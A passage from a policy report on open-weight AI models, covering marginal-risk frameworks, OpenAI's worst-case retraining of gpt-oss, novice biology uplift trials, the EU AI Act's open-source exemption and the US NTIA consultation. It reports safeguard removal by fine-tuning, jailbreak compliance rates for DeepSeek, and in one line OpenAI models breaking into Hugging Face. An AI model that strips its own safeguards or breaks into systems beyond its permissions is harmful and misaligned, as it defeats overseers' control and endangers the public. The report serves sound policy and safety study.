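| Evidence of marginal risk | How much more can the attacker do with an open model than with the internet or a closed model? | Missing |
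| Ease of defence | Could new controls or medicines cancel out the increase? | Missing |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the answer assume about future models and about information online? | Missing |

The existing risk is one of the easier gaps to fill. Mouton and colleagues found 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in a database of 209,706 attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. At least half of the 36 killed nobody. These figures suggest that such attacks are rare and usually fail, but they are a poor guide to the chance that a single attack could cause a pandemic.

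Mouton and colleagues cited estimates that developing a vaccine can cost 10,000 times as much as recreating a dangerous virus. This supports the worry about slow defences that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would later raise. Kapoor and colleagues, however, suspected that information was not an attacker's main obstacle. If so, governments might achieve more by controlling later stages, such as the purchase of materials, than by restricting models.

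Kapoor and colleagues considered only one study complete, an analysis of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. The six they considered incomplete included Seger and colleagues' discussion of hacking. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show by itself that open models add risk.

Open models do not always pass the framework's test, although several of the people who wrote it worked for Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla or other organisations that publish or promote such models. When they applied the framework, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but found that open image models had already added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

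They also noted that the framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. A developer could therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

### Who has to prove it, and when

Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further measures only if research first reduced the uncertainty and showed significant marginal risks. This puts the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, who would rather put it on the developer because a release is permanent. The evidence cannot settle who should bear the burden, because that depends on which mistake would be worse, and the framework has no step for deciding this.

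Gopal and colleagues proposed a way to avoid settling the question in advance. A developer that published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any catastrophe above a certain size that the model helped to cause, whoever committed it, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would charge nothing for models that offered no path to catastrophe, and more for models that were dangerous or whose danger they could not estimate. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for good tests.

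Kapoor and colleagues objected that Gopal and colleagues had given no evidence that this would work. They also warned more generally that developers of open models would struggle to comply with strict liability, because they cannot monitor or prevent what people do with the weights. Advocates of restriction see this inability as the reason to impose liability.

The two groups also had different models in mind. Gopal and colleagues granted that openly releasing current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but were certain that releasing future ones would. A control group in 2023 could have shown whether Llama 2 was helping anyone, but not whether its successors would. Predictions about future models are reasonable grounds for preparing a rule but weaker grounds for applying it to existing models. Much of the anger in 2023 came from people who expected governments to restrict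 existing models because of such predictions.

### How small risks add up

Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can mislead if everyone uses the latest models as the baseline. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warned that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear jump. The warning came from OpenAI researchers explaining why the company had felt able to publish a model, not from opponents of open release.

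Suppose the chance of a serious attack in the next decade is 1 in 1,000, and ten developers each release a model that makes an attack 10% more likely than it was before that release. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with others.

| After release | Chance of an attack | Increase over the previous baseline | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
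| 2 | 1.21 in 1,000 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61 in 1,000 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59 in 1,000 | 10% | 159% |

All ten developers can truthfully report that their model adds only 10% to the risk, yet together the releases more than double it. Each release also adds more risk than the last. The first adds 0.10 in 1,000 and the tenth adds 0.24, although both score the same on a test of marginal risk. A developer that publishes carelessly also raises the baseline for everyone else, which makes the next release look safer than it otherwise would.

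Measuring every model from a fixed starting point, however, would blame the tenth developer for risks that the first nine created, and withholding the tenth model would not remove those risks. The example also assumes that each model adds some risk. Models that only match those already available add none, however many are released. Better defences could also bring the total risk back down.

Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, a government might set a ceiling of 2 in 1,000 on absolute risk. The eighth release would be the first to exceed it, although it raises the risk by no larger a percentage than the first release did. Its developer would probably call this unfair, but a rule based only on marginal risk would never block any release in the series.

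### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did their study before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open model by how often it refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

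OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It remained as capable as before. They then trained it to answer difficult biology questions using a web browser. Similar training in hacking had little effect. SecureBio, a non-profit whose staff had helped to run the 2023 hackathon, provided some of the biology tests.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and about as well on SecureBio's. OpenAI had already judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Among the open models compared, gpt-oss was generally the most capable, beating the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by roughly three to five points on SecureBio's tests. On most of the biology tests, however, at least one existing open model came close to the version of gpt-oss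 that OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk, and these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss probably looked further ahead of them than it was. For the comparison with o3, they used a version that did not refuse biology questions, to represent the most that an attacker might extract from the closed model by trickery. If OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring stop most such attempts, this comparison understates how much an attacker gains from having the weights of gpt-oss.

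The study is better evidence about open weights than the 2024 work, because it covers what people can do to a published model. It doesn't show whether a person could carry out an attack with the retrained model. The tests mostly used harmless questions in place of difficult stages of the process, and that model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published its methods and a long list of their limits. Wallace and colleagues expected the conclusion to go out of date, because at the current pace even small open models might eventually reach the level OpenAI considers high-risk.

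### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help people with physical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the making of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous requests switched off.

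Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have made no difference or doubled people's chances, but they probably did not triple them.

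Another study published that month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models answered over 17% of biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure to someone who then makes mistakes carrying it out, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But both sides can cite good research, since advocates of open release can quote the laboratory trial and advocates of restriction can quote the computer-based study.

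The laboratory trial is only indirect evidence about open weights, because participants used closed models. With their filters off, these models were a reasonable substitute for open models of similar ability with their safeguards removed. But nobody had retrained them for biology, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, and stronger models have appeared since. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real novice would first have to set up. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

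It also covers only novices. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the danger depends on whom the tools help most. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, but only the biologists had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. It is therefore unclear whether their expertise explains the difference.

### A shared test with several baselines

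The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Kapoor and Bommasani, as well as Elizabeth Seger, whose paper had received one of their incomplete scores. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with help from a Chinese developer of open models, cite the gpt-oss study.

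The evidence improved too. In 2023 people were arguing over a hackathon study with 17 participants and no control group. By 2026 researchers had taken up the main objection to that study and run a randomised trial nearly ten times as large. Researchers seldom take up such objections when a dispute is fully polarised.

But people who agree that a release should be judged by what it adds still disagree about what to compare it with. The 2025 report mentions closed models and other technologies as possible comparisons without choosing between them. Hong and colleagues compared AI models with the internet, while Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models, open and closed. A government worried about total risk would compare today's risk with the risk before any of these releases. The same model could look harmless by one standard and dangerous by another, and each camp has a standard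 that favours its position.

The shared test brought the camps closer on method and moved much of the dispute to the choice of baseline. This is still an improvement, because people can openly state and defend a baseline, whereas arguing about who funded a study rarely settles anything. The camps have made less progress on how large an increase should worry anyone. OpenAI called for research on that question in January 2024, and two years later Hong and colleagues reported still no consensus on how much help to a novice would count as meaningful.

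## The open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union agreed on a rule for open models in December 2023, about five weeks after the dispute around Bletchley. Its AI Act exempts developers of most open-source models from some paperwork, but the exemption does not cover the most powerful models, even if they are published. Negotiators could agree partly because the most heated dispute that autumn was over whether to regulate the makers of general-purpose models at all, and people who disagreed about openness often took the same side on that question.

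### Parliament's draft and its open-source critics

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it wanted to regulate high-risk uses of AI, so developers would have had no duties merely for publishing a model. By 2023 the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the makers of "foundation models", which people can adapt to many tasks. Open Future, a think tank that advocates openness, pointed out that in May the Parliament's committees exempted open-source components of AI systems but not open-source foundation models. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

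GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might treat open-source projects like commercial products. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Open Future and LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, set out detailed objections in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Parliament wanted developers to run a quality management system, but volunteers have no staff for that and often no final product to manage. It wanted independent experts involved, which could mean paying auditors, although anyone can already examine an open model. It also wanted developers to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years as a volunteer group without being a legal entity.

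The six organisations accepted basic duties on documentation, data and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but wanted to reserve heavier duties for models that companies sell or that exceed some threshold. They also asked the legislators to state that posting a model on a public repository does not put it on the market, which would have exempted many open releases from the Act altogether. In September The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, also proposed risk-based tiers in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). Openness advocates and people mainly worried about risk had therefore both suggested the same basic structure before the final talks began.

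### The lobbying of autumn 2023

France and Germany nearly ended those talks. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, they asked in November for the proposed rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, arguing that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting early. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that on 18 November the two governments and Italy circulated a paper calling for a code of conduct instead of binding rules.

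Mistral, a Paris start-up, publishes the weights of some of its models. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's minister of state for digital affairs. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence, counts 12 meetings between the German developer Aleph Alpha and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Aleph Alpha wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were also lobbying, so makers of both open and closed models were pressing for lighter rules.

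Their opponents were just as mixed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, called an exemption for foundation models "a dangerous misstep" in *Protect the EU AI Act*. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the institute among the groups that wanted rules, along with the AI Now Institute and Open Future, whose concerns are quite different. An alliance of small and medium-sized technology firms also supported requirements, which weakened the French and German claim to be protecting small companies.

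People attacked motives here too. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the companies had captured the process. The companies did win concessions, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". But the Act imposed binding duties instead of the code of conduct that the three governments had requested.

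The exemption for open-source models was one item in a wider bargain. On 28 November Spain, which was chairing the Council of member governments, asked the others whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no "systemic risk". Its note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), included a draft that presumed a model to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. In the deal of 8 December the negotiators lowered that threshold to 10^25. They also narrowed a duty to evaluate every general-purpose model so that it covered only those with systemic risk. Negotiating over a number allowed each side to concede something without deciding whether openness was good or bad.

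### What the exemption covers

*Article 53* and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the duties.

| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
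| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Developers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data they used, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*. A separate provision exempts finished AI systems under open licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules, which cover chatbots, for example, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need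 to Know about the EU AI Act*.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use, under a "free and open-source licence". The legislators did not define that phrase. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warned that companies could exploit the gap through "open-washing", claiming the benefits of openness while withholding documentation or limiting access.

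In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament, from the Left to the centre-right, asked the Commission to close the gap. In their letter, which the Open Source Initiative posted as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they argued that Meta's Llama models should not count as open source. They objected to the restrictions in Llama's licence and complained that companies withheld code and information about training data.

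The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 gave them most of what they wanted on licences. A developer loses the exemption by limiting a model to research or non-commercial use, forbidding people to pass it on, or requiring a further licence above a certain number of users, as Llama's licence does. The Commission also excludes models that the developer monetises, for instance by charging commercial users or offering the model only on its own website with advertisements. Developers may still sell optional support.

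The Commission, however, asked for less on data than either the letter or the Open Source AI Definition. It also lets a licence forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. The Open Source Initiative requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose. A developer whose licence includes a clause meant only to prevent serious harm could therefore meet the European test but fail the Initiative's.

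### A small model and a large one

A common way to estimate training compute, which the threshold measures, is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token.

Suppose a Canadian start-up trains a model with 8 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^23 calculations. That is above 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, and far below 10^25. If the start-up publishes everything required under a permissive licence, it needs no technical documentation and no representative in Europe. It still has to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from training and publish a summary of its training data. If it later adds a clause requiring companies with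 many users to buy a licence, it needs the documentation and the representative, although the weights and what people can do with them are the same.

Now suppose the start-up trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. This takes about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the open-source exemption no longer applies. The start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It must then meet every duty in the table.

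The start-up can argue that, despite its size, the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards are not grounds for leaving the category, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

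### The code of practice and enforcement

Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Companies that do not sign still have the same duties. The Commission expects them to explain how else they comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

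The duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

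The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, wanted the office to be more active. He complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

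The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the exemption for open-source models.

### Risk or label

The "open source" label matters less than many people on either side assumed. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argued that a strict reading of the term would impose the full systemic-risk duties on most open-weight models and discourage their release, while a loose reading might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The first worry is mistaken, because the developer of a small model that loses the exemption takes on some paperwork but no systemic-risk duties. The second is partly justified, because the developer of a model that qualifies for the exemption need not keep test results for the authorities, although closed models below the systemic-risk threshold are also free of the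 systemic-risk duties.

The best evidence that the exemption rewards the open-source label comes from Open Future, an advocate of openness. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) objected that open models could now be less well documented than closed ones, which would tempt companies to use open licences just to avoid documenting their models. Well-run open projects document their models anyway, so Open Future wanted to keep the tiers and drop the exemption for models. The official reason for the exemption, that open models are already transparent, is only partly true, because weights do not reveal how a developer trained and tested a model.

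Open developers also complain that the exemption gives them too little. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that researchers who publish a general-purpose model under an open licence are exempt from only some of the duties, and that many computer scientists struggle to license their work correctly. The Commission partly addressed such concerns after a public consultation, when it raised its threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 floating-point operations because the smaller examples had come from academic and non-profit researchers. Models above 10^25 face much heavier duties, but few volunteer groups could afford to train one.

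The threshold is also a rough measure of risk. Creative Commons (2023) called it arbitrary and said it had at best a limited relationship to a model's effects. Under the guidelines, a developer that uses distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, need not count the compute that went into the large model. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability but stay below the threshold, and so outside the systemic-risk category unless the Commission designates it. The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. As those improve, a developer could argue that its open model no longer belongs in the category, even though people can do as much harm with it as before.

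Advocates of restriction have the stronger complaint, which is that the Act hardly distinguishes between a powerful model on a company's servers and one that anyone can download. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the large model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, whereas Gopal and colleagues made a version of Llama 2 with no safeguards for about $200. The original developer therefore has to anticipate such changes before publishing. The guidelines call for fuller risk assessments before key decisions, which surely include releasing the weights. But no provision sets out what result should stop a release, whereas Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish only as openly as it had shown to be safe. The Commission can order a recall afterwards, which works for a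 hosted service but cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

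## The United States consultation of 2024 and what became of its advice

The EU's AI Act treats a powerful model much the same whether it stays on a company's servers or anyone can download it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 addressed downloadable models separately. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and to report to the president on their risks, their benefits and possible regulation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, carried out the work.

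### A narrower question

The order limited the consultation to "dual-use foundation models" rather than open AI in general. It defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of weights, suit many tasks, and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Someone who liked small open models but feared large ones could therefore answer without joining either camp.

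NTIA published its questions on 21 February 2024 and gave people until 27 March to reply. Many of the questions in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) were factual. How long does an open model take to match a closed one? Can anyone regain control of weights that have leaked, and at what cost? Do weights count as widely available once 10,000 organisations have them, or a million? Others were about policy, such as whether sites like Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards, and who should write those standards.

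The consultation's questions were better than those the public debate had produced, but Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted some 52 of them and found that most people concentrated on one or two.

### Who answered and what they wanted

NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed any restrictions on open models, citing past attempts to control encryption as a warning. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) cited a review in which 96% of commercial and other code bases contained open-source code. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, agreed that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but stressed that the two differ in important ways.

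In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had submitted a comment favouring openness, describes using AI models to analyse all 332 comments. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus both estimated that about 80% broadly favoured open models. Ball did not check this by hand and guessed that the true share was nearer 70%. The supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association of Manufacturers, which seldom agree. Almost all the organisations that wanted bans or severe limits were non-profits concerned with AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for restrictions, although people often accused them of wanting regulation to keep out competitors.

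Counting people only as supporters or opponents hides a good deal of what they thought. Many of the people Ball counted as supporters thought that developers should keep their most advanced models closed at first and publish them, or similar ones, after a delay. In 2023, Seger and colleagues had recommended something close to this for some models, but a critic had described their paper as a call for a ban.

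The commenters did not represent the public either. Aaronson found that most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, that few consumers replied and that NTIA had not publicised the consultation widely. She cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The poll was published by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, and the word "powerful" probably encouraged people to say no. Still, the gap is wide enough to make it hard to accept Ball's conclusion that society had made its position clear and that the burden of proof should therefore fall on advocates of restriction.

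The quality of the evidence in comments matters more than the number of comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies, but not significantly more research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business association, urged NTIA to rely on "sound science" and not on unsubstantiated concerns about open models. Tran and colleagues do not report separate results for NTIA's consultation, so the respondents to it may not have followed the general pattern.

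The camps agreed on one point. NTIA's eventual report quotes both Google and the Future of Life Institute as saying that openness is a matter of degree. The official process, with its specific questions, seems to have brought out more agreement than the public quarrel had.

### The report of July 2024

NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It judged open models by their marginal risk, as Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, had urged. NTIA had already leaned towards this approach during the consultation, when its head, Alan Davidson, said the agency had learned the importance of measuring marginal risk, according to CDO Magazine. Most commenters accepted the approach.

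NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three tests:

- Models with published weights must pose more of it than similar closed models.
- Large general models must pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models must add to what people can already do with published ones.

The last test applied only to proposals to restrict weights. It is a sensible way to judge what a restriction could achieve, but small increases in risk can add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned a year later. NTIA partly guarded against this by adding that it is unwise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

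The agency then compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from criminals and rival states, but it would slow safety research, might push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Promoting openness without monitoring would leave the government unable to anticipate new dangers. NTIA chose monitoring, finding too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were justified then or that they never would be.

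NTIA claimed more about biological weapons than the evidence supported. It wrote that no current model gave more help than information on the internet. The RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024 had found no significant effect, but both were too small to rule one out.

The order's definition also left out some of the clearest harm. NTIA acknowledged that people use open models far smaller than the order's threshold to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues had found a complete study of marginal risk for only one harm, the sexual images of children. The number of weights was also becoming a poor guide to a model's ability. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which was below the threshold, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests.

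### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA proposed that the government first collect evidence by testing models, funding research and, if appropriate, requiring developers to undergo audits. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold and its marginal risks substantially outweighed its benefits, the government would restrict access to that class of models or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials.

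NTIA admitted a problem that affects its whole plan. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so they might find proof of danger only when it is too late to withhold the weights. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. If open models tend to match the best closed ones after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the government can test a closed model now to learn what an open model will soon be able to do.

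The plan therefore depends on how long the delay lasts. In 2024 Ball put it at 12 to 18 months, and Withers thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. Instead it seems to have shrunk, since Özcan and colleagues later wrote that open models catch up within a few months. That leaves an agency very little time to test a model, consult experts and write a rule.

NTIA illustrated the last two steps with an invented case in which AI models help more people make a weapon. The table shows the responses an agency might consider, depending on whom the model helps and how easily that person can get the materials. "Models" means restricting access to certain classes of models, both open and closed. "Fine-tuning" means controlling the data that customers can use to adapt closed models.

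| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
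| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cases but the only option in two, where the law already controls the materials tightly. It is never an option for a model that helps only people with doctorates, although NTIA treated the danger of expert scientists inventing new weapons separately. Few people in either camp had offered anything this specific, but the cases were only illustrations, and NTIA left real thresholds to subject experts. It also wrote that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

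### Praise and criticism

Advocates of open release, including Mozilla and the technology policy groups Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the report. Mozilla also asked for more public money for open-source AI in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*. The advocates had reason to be pleased, because NTIA (2024) had announced the report under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The headline left out the plan for monitoring risks, which NTIA mentioned in the announcement's first sentence. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) contrasts NTIA's public support for open models with the more cautious report, which weighed risks as well as benefits and kept restrictions available for later.

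Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, favoured openness but called the assessment inconclusive and argued that the wider debate had neglected the armed forces. The Pentagon can hire a different company to maintain systems built on open models, whereas the seller of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor. Dahlgren wanted the Pentagon to measure such benefits before anyone restricted open models.

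Advocates of restriction could object that the plan put the burden of proof on them even though NTIA conceded that the proof might come too late. NTIA replied in effect that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether the ban was justified. This argument holds for models whose worst effects are limited, but it is a weak reason to publish a model that might help cause a pandemic.

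Aaronson complained that NTIA had asked the public for its views but never responded to them, and likened the process to talking to a brick wall. The criticism is only partly fair. Aaronson writes that NTIA gave no details of the comments in its report, but the endnotes quote many of them by name. Still, quoting a comment does not answer it, and people who sent one in could not easily tell whether it had changed anything.

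### The repeal and DeepSeek R1

President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA published the report the order had commissioned. NTIA's recommendations had never been binding. The repeal also ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Its permissive licence allowed anyone to use, alter and sell it. Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry.

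NTIA had considered whether withholding American weights might stop rival countries from building on them. R1 weakened that argument for restriction, because a Chinese company had now published a model that Americans wanted to build on. It also strengthened NTIA's point that restrictions achieve little if other countries keep publishing. Officials in Washington became more concerned about whose open models the world would use than about whether open models were too dangerous to publish. But R1 did not show that open models were safe, since a capable model that anyone can alter poses the same risks whichever country it comes from.

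The new administration asked for public comments on a national AI Action Plan, and the replies again favoured openness. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) quotes IBM's view that the benefits of faster open-source AI development would outweigh the security risks. MIT's computer science laboratory argued that neither open nor closed licences would keep AI from determined, well-funded adversaries.

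The plan, published in July 2025, let developers decide whether to publish their weights but called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It gave the same practical reasons as NTIA, such as research and the protection of confidential data, and added that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values". Ball, who had counted the comments in 2024, had joined the White House by then and helped write the plan. The plan also gave NTIA a new task, encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

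### What the government built

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the institution best placed to carry out the monitoring. In 2024 it began testing closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, as NTIA recommended. The department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for dangers to national security and to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with the Communist Party's positions.

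| What NTIA proposed | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test leading closed models for early warning | The AI Safety Institute began this and CAISI continued it, with developers taking part voluntarily |
| Track the gap between open and closed models | CAISI compared Chinese open-weight models with American ones |
| Compel audits and disclosure if appropriate | The repeal ended the order's compulsory reporting |
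| Set thresholds and prepare responses for each risk | The Action Plan included none for open weights |
| Control dangerous materials where that works better | The Action Plan called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders |
| Support open models | The Action Plan promised researchers better access to computing power |

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported in September 2025 that they trailed the best American models and were much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

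These evaluations help a business choose a model, but they answer only part of NTIA's question. To judge marginal risk, CAISI would also have to measure what an attacker could do with a retrained model, and refusal rates are a poor guide to that. Testing Chinese models helps to show whether Americans should trust them, but an American open-weight model could cross one of NTIA's thresholds just as easily.

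### Polarisation, politics or China

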